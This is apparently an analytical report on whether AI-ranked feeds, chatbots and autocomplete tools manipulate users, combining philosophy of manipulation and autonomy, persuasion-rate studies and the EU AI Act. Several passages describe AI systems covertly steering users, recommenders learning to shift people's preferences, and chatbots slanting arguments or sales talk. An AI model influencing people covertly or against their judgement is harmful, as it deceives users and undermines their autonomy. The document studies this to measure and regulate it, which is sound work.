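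In 2025 Noggle proposed defining manipulation as getting somebody to make a mistake, which would cover both trickery and pressure. In his view, trickery gives people a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because a parent who buys a child a phone to end weeks of nagging may have judged correctly that peace was worth the money.

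### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to the target's judgement, and coercion openly removes every acceptable choice but one. Manipulation works because the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

They illustrate this with two stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. They behave badly but don't manipulate her, because she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. In the second, she plans to spend the evening drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends hear about the plan and post articles on the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will see them. The articles lead her to decide against drinking. Her friends have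 manipulated her, because she wrongly thought the decision was entirely her own.

An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers can guess roughly why a health warning is on the packet. But if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to put it there, hoping smokers would switch to drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated. The influence would have been hidden because an assumption people normally rely on was false.

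AI researchers often use this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that influence doesn't have to be hidden to be manipulative. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that her Twitter feed favours posts that arouse emotion and that the radicals she follows want to make her angry. She still comes away angrier at the media and the left. Susser and his co-authors say of similar cases that someone who can't resist an open influence has been coerced, and that someone who gives in when they could resist has simply acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits Marianne very well, because nobody forced her to do anything and she might not be able to name any reason for her anger.

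Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a sneaky car salesman stops being a manipulator as soon as his customer sees through him. Whether he counts as one then depends on how alert the victim is, which gives governments a reason to educate the public instead of restraining the salesman. The idea of manipulative practices answers part of this objection, since under it the salesman's strategy determines whether he is manipulative.

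Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons to. The manipulator may still care a great deal about whether such reasons exist. Parents who trick a child into eating vegetables know that vegetables are good for her, but they choose the trick because it works.

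To apply this to software, one can ask whether the designers would have used the same method even if it had shown users no reasons. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends its users reminders to be mindful. If the designers would have sent them anyway, because reminders bring people back to the app, they are manipulating. (Klenk's own text gives the answers to this test the wrong way round, but his definition makes clear which he means.)

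His definition is broad and covers most advertising. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Anyone who uses his definition in the argument about autonomy therefore has to explain separately what is wrong with carelessness.

### One feed, different verdicts

Suppose Ben's social network uses a language model to find hostile political posts and moves them far down his feed. The operator deliberately doesn't disclose this. Nobody has told Ben anything false, and he could still find the posts by scrolling far enough. After a week he feels slightly warmer towards the other party and doesn't know why, much like the people in Piccardi's experiment.

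The operator might have any of three motives. It might think that insults bury good arguments, and want readers to find those arguments. It might want to please advertisers, who dislike quarrels, without caring what readers learn. Or it might think that the anger is justified and want readers to overlook it. The feed is the same in each case, but the verdicts differ:

| Manipulation is... | To reveal arguments | To please advertisers | To conceal justified anger |
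|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | No | Yes |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Noggle's earlier account doesn't count the operator that wants to please advertisers as manipulative, because it isn't trying to lead Ben astray. Klenk would call it manipulative because it would have demoted the posts whatever effect this had on Ben's understanding. Klenk would also object to an operator that wanted Ben to be calmer for his own good and used whatever calmed him.

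An honest public announcement would change only the last row. The announcement would have to give the operator's motive. An operator that announced the demotion but lied about the reason would be in the same position as the alcohol industry with its health warnings.

These verdicts assume that a person decided to demote the posts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on software that learns to influence people without anyone planning it. The paper describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

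The software has an incentive of its own to influence Ben if a ranking model learned the demotion rule because calmer users came back more often, but not if an engineer wrote the rule by hand.

Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. One sign is that it would behave differently if its actions had different results. If demoting hostile posts stopped bringing Ben back, a system that intended to bring him back would try something else, whereas a system following a fixed rule would keep demoting them.

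Influence can be more or less covert, and it isn't obvious what Ben has to be unaware of for it to count as covert. He probably knows that software ranks his feed. He may not know that it demotes hostility, and he almost certainly doesn't know how this affects his feelings about the other party. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single answer would suit every context.

Harm is the hardest criterion to judge. Warmer feelings towards opponents seem like a benefit, but anyone who thinks the anger was deserved will consider them a harm. In the experiment on hiding toxic posts, people with the filter also had more anxiety and depression than those without it, though nobody has repeated the experiment yet.

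Carroll and his co-authors don't combine the four factors into a definition, because they think each raises unsolved problems. The list still helps an operator decide what to fix. If the problem is a training incentive, the operator can change the reward. Telling people about the demotion would address covertness but not the incentive.

### What makes a belief one's own

The feed violates Ben's cognitive autonomy only if it leaves him with a belief or attitude that is in some sense not his own. Philosophers explain this in two main ways.

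One standard is whether Ben endorses the attitude on reflection. Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version in a 1971 essay on freedom of the will. He described an addict who wants a drug but doesn't identify with that desire and wants not to be moved by it. By this standard, Ben's warmer feelings are his own if he thinks them over and is glad to have them, even if a hidden ranking system produced them.

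But an influence may also change the standards a person uses when reflecting. Alfred Mele illustrated this in 1995 with a story about two philosophers. Ann works all day because she cares about philosophy more than anything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has her brainwashed overnight, and she wakes up with Ann's values. Beth now wholeheartedly approves of her devotion to work when she reflects on it, as Ann does. Most people feel that Ann's values are her own and that Beth's aren't, although both would pass any test of endorsement equally well.

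The other kind of theory therefore looks at how the person came to have the attitude. In 1991 John Christman proposed that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist the process that formed it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their reflection must also be free from anything that impairs it, such as the brainwashing itself. Beth would have fought the dean's plan, so on this theory she isn't autonomous with respect to her new values.

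Christman's condition is fairly easy to meet, since it doesn't require people to have chosen their upbringing or to remember where each opinion came from, which hardly anybody could do. Susser and colleagues set a similarly modest standard. They reject the ideal of a wholly uninfluenced person and, borrowing a phrase from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, describe an autonomous person as "part author" of his own life.

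If Christman is right, the same feed can violate one user's autonomy but not another's. Ben might not mind learning that his network had demoted insults, while Ana might be furious. The third premise is then true of some hidden influences on some people, and an operator can't tell which without finding out what its users would have resisted.

Sarah Buss attacks the premise more directly in an influential 2005 paper. She argues that manipulators leave people to make their own choices, and usually depend on their doing so. She also argues that autonomous people would not want a life free from manipulation, because a good deal of courtship consists of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that false information makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen, which reduces their autonomy in some way even if they still choose for themselves. It also suggests that the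 manipulation people welcome in courtship may not be wrongful. This second reply is convincing only if something other than autonomy distinguishes wrongful manipulation from the rest, or if the difference is whether people welcome the manipulation, which is close to Christman's test.

### Wrong without harm

On this argument, the influence wrongs people even when it does them good. One of the encyclopedia's examples supports this. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would excuse him but would still prefer that he had found an honest way to help. If so, manipulation counts against an action even when other reasons outweigh it.

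*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for this view. The Kantian reason is that manipulation fails to respect people as agents who decide for themselves. The welfarist reason, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that manipulation replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their situation. Only the Kantian reason fully supports the conclusion, because the welfarist objection would no longer apply if an operator did know better than Ben what was good for him.

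Some philosophers reject the general presumption that manipulation is wrong. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. Shlomo Cohen, who defines manipulation broadly, says it isn't typically bad, since people constantly use small manipulations to smooth over awkwardness and calm one another's insecurities.

These objections have less force against the more cautious conclusion that an operator owes its users a justification for hidden influence they would have resisted, and that the truth of the resulting belief doesn't provide one. Gibert could accept this if users have a right not to be secretly steered. Cohen's examples don't count against it, because few people would object to a friend's tact.

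### Objections

Defenders of these systems often point out that all communication influences people. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a measured change of opinion as proof of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that a definition covering all intentional influence would classify a program that chooses maths exercises to improve students' understanding as manipulative. But the second premise is about how the influence works. Ana's post gives Ben reasons he can examine and reject, whereas he can't examine a ranking rule he doesn't know exists.

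Software has no intentions, so it is harder to say whether it can manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulators must intend to hide their influence, so a feed that learned to demote posts without its operator noticing would not be manipulating its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives: dropping the requirement of intent, saying that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blaming designers who took too little care to prevent it. An advantage of blaming careless designers is that they could have acted differently. Researchers have published simulations of recommenders that learn to change their users, so a company that trains a recommender to optimize for long-term results without checking for this can hardly call the outcome unforeseeable.

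Operators can also say that users chose the filter. Carroll and his co-authors say that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it have been persuaded, not manipulated. But consent covers only what people understood when they gave it. When Ben turned on a filter that promised to remove manipulation, he agreed to lose some insults, but not all the shopkeepers' strong arguments. With the silent feed, he agreed only to the terms of service.

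Another defence is that an unfiltered feed isn't neutral either. Even showing the newest posts first favours people who post constantly. Supporters of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, make the same point about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. The encyclopedia's reply is an example set on a crowded subway train. Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, an operator has to put the posts in some order, but it is still responsible for its reasons for choosing that order.

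The objection is stronger against claims about harm. A critic who says that a feed made Ben worse off has to compare it with an alternative, such as a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social network at all, and each might have changed him in a different way. Critics who argue instead that the influence was hidden or careless avoid this problem, because they don't have to show that the feed left him worse off.

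Finally, a good filter may make its users more autonomous. On the account in Noggle's 1996 paper, a therapist who uses conditioning to bring patients' desires into line with their own judgement isn't manipulating them, although the method doesn't involve argument. A feed with fewer insults might likewise help Ben think better about the high street. But this doesn't justify keeping the filtering secret, since the operator could demote the same posts and tell him. If the benefit would vanish once he knew, that is some evidence that it didn't come from better reasoning.

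### Asking users how they want to change

An obvious way to learn what users would have resisted is to ask them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that recommenders can't avoid manipulating people without asking about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, somebody with a guilty pleasure likes a film but wishes they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

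People also care about how they change. Ben might be pleased to become more tolerant by talking to his neighbours, but annoyed if a secret ranking rule had the same effect. The method of penalising shifts in taste leaves this out. It treats the changes that a random feed would cause as natural, but a user may dislike some of those changes and welcome others that only a recommender would cause.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and get the user's permission before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's contents so they can avoid certain reactions. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Somebody who had watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether this reflected a real taste or a passing one.

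The prediction is the weak point. A single post changes hardly anybody, so asking users about each one would be pointless and tiresome. The changes over many posts may be large enough to matter, but they are hard to forecast, as Carroll's earlier simulation showed. It would be more practical to ask users about a policy, for instance whether Ben would like to see fewer insults if this might also leave him less angry with the other party.

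Carroll and his co-authors suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. Approval afterwards is weak evidence on its own, because Beth would approve too. Asking both before and after would be more informative. If Ben said in January that he didn't want to become more partisan and said in June that he was glad he had, the operator would have a reason to look into what happened in between.

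Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might learn to change users' meta-preferences and then satisfy them. Companies also have little reason to honour a user's wish to use their product less, and perhaps they shouldn't honour some other wishes, such as a request for help in hating a neighbour. Even so, asking users would settle several disputes about the silent feed. If Ben knew about the demotion and had agreed to it beforehand, the influence would no longer be hidden, and he would probably pass Christman's test. Only Klenk's complaint about an operator that doesn't care what readers learn would remain.

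### From hidden persuaders to cognitive liberty

The fear that somebody is secretly controlling people's minds is much older than recommender systems. Its best-known modern statement is Vance Packard's 1957 bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*. Packard accused advertisers of using psychoanalytic methods to find people's "hidden weaknesses and frailties" and sell to them. "Brainwashing" had entered English only a few years earlier, in reports about communist China, so his readers were used to the idea that experts could take over a mind.

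One of the researchers in the book was James Vicary, who claimed that women in supermarkets blinked so rarely that they must be in a light trance. Later in 1957, Vicary said that a cinema in New Jersey had flashed messages during films, too briefly for anyone to notice, telling the audience to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. Sales of Coca-Cola had supposedly risen by 18% and sales of popcorn by more than half.

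Vicary never published his data. In 1962 he told the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to mean anything, and later writers have doubted that he ran the experiment. Real subliminal effects seem to be small and to depend on what people already want. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand at students, too fast for them to read. The flashes made students more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

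The story was retracted, but philosophers still use subliminal advertising as their standard example of influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that popular accounts of its power are almost certainly wildly exaggerated. The power of advertising in general may be exaggerated too. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whose demons made him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Four decades later, Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of research and concluded that some advertising is manipulative, but that critics vastly overestimate its influence.

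Today this worry is often discussed in terms of "cognitive liberty". Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, two American campaigners, promoted the term from about 2000, mainly in debates about drugs and technologies that act on the brain. The legal scholar Nita Farahany defined it in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, and extended it to the digital tools companies use to influence people. Cognitive liberty overlaps with the older legal right to freedom of thought.

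The phrase names an interest that more familiar terms, such as consumer protection and privacy, don't fully cover. The silent feed costs Ben no money and needn't reveal anything private about him, but he might still object to it. The phrase also covers influence that does no measurable harm, which is the hardest kind to criticise in other terms.

But "mind control" implies very strong influence. Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for a complete reprogramming of someone's values, as in Beth's case. The field experiments found shifts of a few points on a 100-point scale, which leave each person's mind mostly as it was. "Liberty" can also wrongly suggest that people's minds were free from influence before the software arrived.

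Describing people as controlled can itself be disrespectful. The encyclopedia notes that people may use the idea of manipulation to dismiss choices they consider irrational, especially when those making them have little power. If the shopkeepers decide that Ben supports closing the high street because of an algorithm, they may feel that they no longer have to answer his arguments, even though those arguments may be good wherever he first read them.

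## Telling this influence apart from ordinary media effects

To blame Ben's opinion on an algorithm, the shopkeepers would have to show that the feed did something to him that a local newspaper couldn't have done. Newspapers choose what to print, television channels favour one side, and campaigners repeat whatever works. Researchers have measured these effects for decades, and their results are a baseline for judging software.

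### The persuasion rate

A message that hardly anyone receives can't move a whole town, however convincing it is. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, therefore compared studies by their persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and weren't already persuaded. As a fraction, the rate is

f = (y₁ − y₀) / [(e₁ − e₀) × (1 − b)]

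Here y₁ is the share of people in the group the persuader targeted who take the position, and y₀ is the same share in the comparison group. The shares of these groups that received the message are e₁ and e₀, respectively. The share who would have taken the position without any message is b. Researchers seldom know b, so they usually use y₀ instead.

The formula assumes that people who take the position either would have done so anyway (b) or weren't yet persuaded, received the message and changed their minds (e × f × (1 − b)). Subtracting the comparison group's total from the targeted group's and solving for f gives the formula.

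In the earlier example, a message raised support for the street closure from 40% to 44%. Everybody in one group had seen the message, so the rate was about 7%. If the message had been a leaflet that only half of that group read, the rate would be 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.6), or about 13%.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey includes these examples:

| Message | Effect on the whole group, in percentage points | Persuasion rate |
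|---|---|---|
| Canvassers urging people in New Haven to vote, 1998 | 2.4 | 15.6% |
| Fox News arriving on local cable, 2000 | 0.4 | 11.6% |
| An independent television station in Russia, 1999 | 2.2 | 10.2% |
| A free subscription to the *Washington Post*, 2005 | 11.2 | 20.0% |

The raw effects of the three news sources differ by a factor of 28, but their persuasion rates differ only by a factor of two. The *Washington Post* figure is the least reliable because it is based on people's own reports of how they voted, and most of the experiment's other measures didn't clearly change.

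### Fox News on cable

When Fox News launched in 1996, it had to convince each local cable company to carry it, often in place of another channel. Neighbouring towns got it in different years, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences in timing to compare votes in 9,256 towns.

Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in towns that didn't. Voting trends in the two sets of towns had not been diverging before the channel arrived. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationally, probably enough to decide the 2000 election. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition weakens a slanted source's influence.

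The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. In one set of surveys, about 17% of people said they had watched Fox News in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least half an hour of it in a viewing diary. The channel convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the larger group is counted as its audience, and 11% to 28% if the smaller group is.

Later studies also found effects from Fox News. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the fact that a channel's position in the cable line-up affects how much people watch it. Among viewers who watched an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week because of its position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) found that the channel moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020.

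Seven weeks of X's algorithm left users' party identity unchanged. But if television took years to shift it, an experiment that short can't rule out that a feed would eventually do the same.

### Campaigns and changing the channel

Election campaigns set a much lower baseline. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. They say the earlier experiments support at most one voter persuaded in every 175 during the last two months of a campaign, and their best guess from that evidence is one in 800.

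Campaign contact months before a general election often changed people's preferences, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also shifted votes in primaries and on ballot measures, by about 3 percentage points on average. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election, voters have heard the arguments and can rely on party labels. Similarly, chatbots changed Americans' views of Trump less than Canadians' and Poles' views of newer politicians.

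Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the zero effect. The experiments randomly chose which voters to contact, so an opponent who didn't know the list couldn't have targeted its response to only those voters.

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the same two researchers, Broockman and Kalla (2025), also tested what happens when people change their main source of news. They used television viewing records to find regular Fox News viewers and paid a random group of them to watch CNN for a month. According to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), the experiment took place in September 2020 with 763 participants. About 40% of them were offered $15 an hour to watch CNN, provided they passed quizzes about what had aired. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

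After a period away from Fox News, viewers were more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election. Broockman and Kalla say in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the viewers rated Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer, but that there was no effect on how they voted. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox News and to their old opinions.

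Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to "partisan coverage filtering", in which each channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out others. Fox News, for instance, had said little about Trump's mistakes in handling the pandemic, while CNN had said little about the diplomatic agreements between Israel and two Arab states. Human editors did this filtering, so hiding relevant facts without saying anything false is an ordinary media effect, even if an algorithm now does some of it.

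Some prominent broadcasts have little effect. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed data on televised election debates and found that even the highest persuasion rates consistent with the data were modest.

### X's algorithm on the same scale

Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, 25.2% of those told to switch to the algorithmic feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those told to stay. The reported difference is 5.5 percentage points, calculated before rounding.

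To get a persuasion rate, we also need the difference in exposure. In the whole sample, Gauthier and colleagues found that 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If that was true of both groups, and the rest used the other feed, about 85% of one group and 15% of the other were on the algorithm. The gap is then about 0.7, and the persuasion rate is

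0.055 / (0.7 × 0.804) = 0.098

or about 10%. This is close to the 11.6% for Fox News, but the estimate is very imprecise. The margin of error around the 5.5 points runs from 0.8 to 10.2, which corresponds to persuasion rates from about 1% to 18%.

The persuasion rate also depends on the assumed gap in exposure. It would be 7% if everyone had kept to their assigned feed, and 20% if the gap had been 0.35. The same problem arises in *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how political blame affects donations. Its persuasion rate is 0.94% if the messages reached everybody they could have, but 9.45% if they reached only a tenth of those people.

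The formula also assumes that the share of people already persuaded is the same among those who receive a message as in the whole group, a weakness Jun and Lee (2018) set out in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that reaches 10% of a group in which 80% would vote anyway, and raises turnout by 1 point. The formula gives a persuasion rate of 50%. In a group of 1,000, that means the mailing reached 100 people, 20 of whom weren't going to vote, and won over ten of those 20. But if the mailing had reached only people who weren't going to vote, it would have won over ten out of 100, a rate of 10%.

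Jun and Lee therefore calculate a range, assuming that the message never pushes anyone in the opposite direction and that nobody does the reverse of what the experiment asks. With the figures from X and 85% compliance in both groups, their method gives a persuasion rate between 7% and about 37% for the whole group, before allowing for sampling error. The 10% figure is one plausible value within that range.

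The rate also depends on the question. With the same exposure gap, it is about 16% for lacking a positive view of Zelensky. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on their answers to either question. So the 10% describes how one group of users answered one question in the summer of 2023, not a fixed property of X's algorithm.

### Why size can't settle the question

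Even if X's algorithm and Fox News had the same persuasion rate, they could have persuaded people in different ways. DellaVigna and Gentzkow distinguish models in which a message changes people's beliefs from models in which it changes only their behaviour. The distinction affects whether persuasion is good for its audience. In a simple model where people judge information rationally, receiving more of it can't make them worse off, but a message that works through emotion might.

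Even for Fox News, it isn't clear how the channel influenced viewers. DellaVigna and Kaplan considered whether viewers had sensibly learned from the channel or had failed to allow for its bias. If they had learned sensibly, they would have discounted the coverage more as the bias became obvious, so the effect should have faded. It didn't shrink between 2000 and 2004, which supports the explanation that viewers failed to allow for the bias.

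Some of the highest persuasion rates come from familiar methods. When fundraisers for a university in North Carolina knocked on doors, about 30% of those who answered gave money. In another experiment, almost 11% gave to an out-of-state charity that people consistently ranked last of five. DellaVigna and Gentzkow take this as a sign that people don't always give because they want to support the cause. Embarrassment may make a request at the door more persuasive than an algorithm, though it is a worse reason to be persuaded.

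A new kind of influence can still have a small effect. Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot raised support for its side by only about a percentage point, but no newspaper could have inserted that argument into a private conversation about something else. Testing whether software influences people differently from older media requires experiments that change one part of the process at a time.

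### Seven tests

One test is to show people the same content without the software. If the posts in Ben's feed change his mind just as much when he reads them in a printed newsletter, the posts and their selection explain the effect, and delivery by an app adds nothing. If the newsletter has less effect, something about the app's delivery matters, such as its timing or the chance to reply. The autocomplete researchers ran a version of this test by giving some people a plain list of the assistant's arguments.

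The test is harder to run on a feed, because the software's main job is choosing posts. Comparing the feed with a second newsletter, compiled by a human editor from the same pool of posts, would show how much the algorithm's choices contributed. Some content also has no exact equivalent elsewhere. Kim and Carlson (2026) argue that research on media effects overlooks how platforms transform the content people consume. For example, a television report changes somewhat when it reaches Ben as a short clip with an angry caption.

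Researchers can compare the software's targeted changes with the same amount of random hiding or rewording. If both have the same effect, the cause is the disruption to the feed or the smoother wording, not what the software selects or says. If only the targeted changes have an effect, the selection or the slant is probably the cause. In the toxicity experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.20 standard deviations higher with the toxicity filter than with random hiding. For a writing tool, the equivalent control would be an assistant that suggests equally fluent text with no consistent slant.

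One test is to reverse the operator's instructions. If opinions then move in the opposite direction, the operator can steer them, as happened with the favourable and critical writing assistants. If opinions move the same way whatever the instructions, the cause may be an unintended tendency of the model, such as making writers sound more extreme. A positive result shows who controls the influence, but it doesn't prove that the influence is new, because newspaper owners can also change their paper's line.

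One test is to tell people about the influence. If the effect then disappears, it probably depended on their not knowing, which supports the charge of hidden manipulation. An effect that remains is harder to interpret.

**Asking whether people endorse the change.** Researchers could tell Ben how the feed had changed people like him and ask whether he was glad. They would have to ask both before and after the change. The complaint that the feed had overridden users' judgement would be weaker if most of them approved, and stronger if most objected and wanted the change undone.

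Measuring beliefs again later can help distinguish the software's influence from ordinary media effects. An effect that fades within weeks resembles those of campaign contact and of watching CNN for a month. An effect that lasts longer than that of the same material on television would suggest that the software had changed something else, such as which accounts a person follows. But an effect that fades may still be harmful, because people open their feeds every day, which could renew it. Lempinen reports a similar point about television, where a favourite channel keeps renewing its viewers' loyalties.

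One test is to withhold the user's personal data from the software, or to show the user a feed designed for somebody else. If the software then persuades the user less, its influence depends on tailoring that a newspaper can't match, because a newspaper prints the same front page for everyone. If the effect stays the same, the software works more like a mass broadcast. In the largest chatbot experiments, information about the user made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, though nobody has run an equally clear test on a political feed.

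### Which tests researchers have run

The table shows which comparisons the main experiments made. "Yes" means the researchers ran the test, whatever the result, and "partly" means they collected relevant evidence without a clean comparison.

| Experiment | Same content, no software | Random control | Instructions changed | Users told | Endorsement | Measured later | Personal data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
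| X's algorithm | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Hostile posts moved up or down | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Five alternative rankers | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Toxicity filter | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Slanted autocomplete | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Political chatbots (2025) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot selling books | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
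| Covert political chatbot | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |

X's algorithm is marked "partly" for persistence because people who switched it off kept their opinions and kept following the same accounts, but nobody surveyed them again months later. The political chatbots are marked "partly" because researchers compared their conversations with a fixed message from the same model, and the two contained different text. The book experiment is marked "partly" because the search page used for comparison promoted the same books but lacked both the chatbot and its sales talk.

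The autocomplete experiments are the best evidence that software has an effect of its own. The autocomplete assistant changed opinions more than a list of its arguments did, its influence reversed when the researchers reversed its slant, and warnings didn't reduce its influence. But the researchers measured opinions only in the short term. A person who constantly suggested arguments for one side while someone wrote might also have the same effect, and nobody has compared the two.

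The evidence that feeds differ from ordinary media is weaker. Moving hostile posts up in a feed and moving them down changed users' feelings in opposite directions, so the choice of posts matters. But a newspaper editor who printed more hostile letters might change readers' feelings in the same way. The X experiment shows that a commercial algorithm can shift opinions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm's selection of posts from the effects of its personalisation or of the posts themselves.

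The endorsement column has the fewest entries, although endorsement bears most directly on whether people's autonomy has suffered. The book experiment came closest to measuring it, by checking whether people still wanted their book once they knew about the sponsorship, but keeping a free book is a weak sign of approval. Researchers who already survey their participants could ask about endorsement at little extra cost.

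### If the effect survives disclosure

Suppose a network tells Ben that its algorithm favours the street closure, and he still becomes more supportive of it. He may have reconsidered the arguments and found them good, in which case the influence looks like ordinary persuasion. Or he may have tried to correct for the slant and failed, because he couldn't tell how far it had moved him or what the feed had left out. In that case, the influence looks worse than if the warning had worked.

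Older media often affect people's views even when people know the source. Broockman and Kalla's participants knew they were watching CNN, and most had disliked it from the start, but the coverage still changed some of their opinions. They seem to have learned particular facts without coming to trust the channel more.

People sometimes discount a source they know is biased. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research finding that newspaper endorsements swayed readers only when the paper backed a candidate it wouldn't normally support. In research on financial analysts, large professional investors ignored "buy" recommendations from analysts whose firms also did business with the recommended company, while small investors followed them, even though both groups could have known about the conflict of interest. Whether people are still influenced after a bias is disclosed may therefore depend on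 how experienced they are.

The wording of the disclosure matters too. If people resist the influence after a specific warning but not after a vague one, they were able to resist it but didn't know what to resist.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. After telling everyone about the slant, researchers would give a random half the arguments that the software had left out. If those people changed their minds back, disclosure alone had failed because it didn't supply the missing information. If they read the shopkeepers' case and still supported the closure, they might have good reasons, or their first impression might have stuck. To check, researchers could show a separate group both sides from the start. If that group ended up equally supportive, the slant probably didn't cause the support.

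### What only the platforms can measure

Outside researchers can run most of these tests on chatbots and writing tools because they can build their own versions. Feeds are harder to test. Gauthier and colleagues say that working without X's help left them with a smaller sample and made them rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used. They also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

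A platform has a record of what it showed each user, on phones as well as computers. Combined with survey answers, those records would replace the assumed exposure gap of 0.7 with a measured one, but some uncertainty would remain. Jun and Lee show that knowing exactly who received a message can lower the upper bound on the persuasion rate but doesn't change the lower bound, which is 7% in the X example.

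Platforms also know what their software would have shown under a different rule. They could work out which posts Ben saw only because of his personal data, then stop the software from using such data for a random group of users. They could also reverse a change to the ranking formula for another group. For example, when X cut the weight it gave replies in August 2026, it could have kept the old weight for some users and compared their opinions with everyone else's a few months later.

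In the most valuable experiment, a platform would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other on the day they joined, before they had chosen a feed or the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. It would then track both groups for years, long enough to look for the kind of slow change in party identity that Ash and colleagues found for Fox News.

The platform would still need to ask people what they think, since its logs record only what they read and how they reacted.

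## How law treats manipulation by software

A regulator who suspects a platform of manipulating its users faces some of the same problems of proof. In the European Union, the strictest rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It bans an AI system only if four conditions all hold:

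1. Somebody supplies the system or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

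The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, go through each condition. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because the fines are high. Its reading isn't binding, according to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation.

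### What the ban covers

Subliminal techniques influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works, or how it affects their decisions and opinions. The Commission's examples include images flashed too quickly to notice and "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some things so that people miss others. A feed that secretly moves hostile posts out of sight might fit that description.

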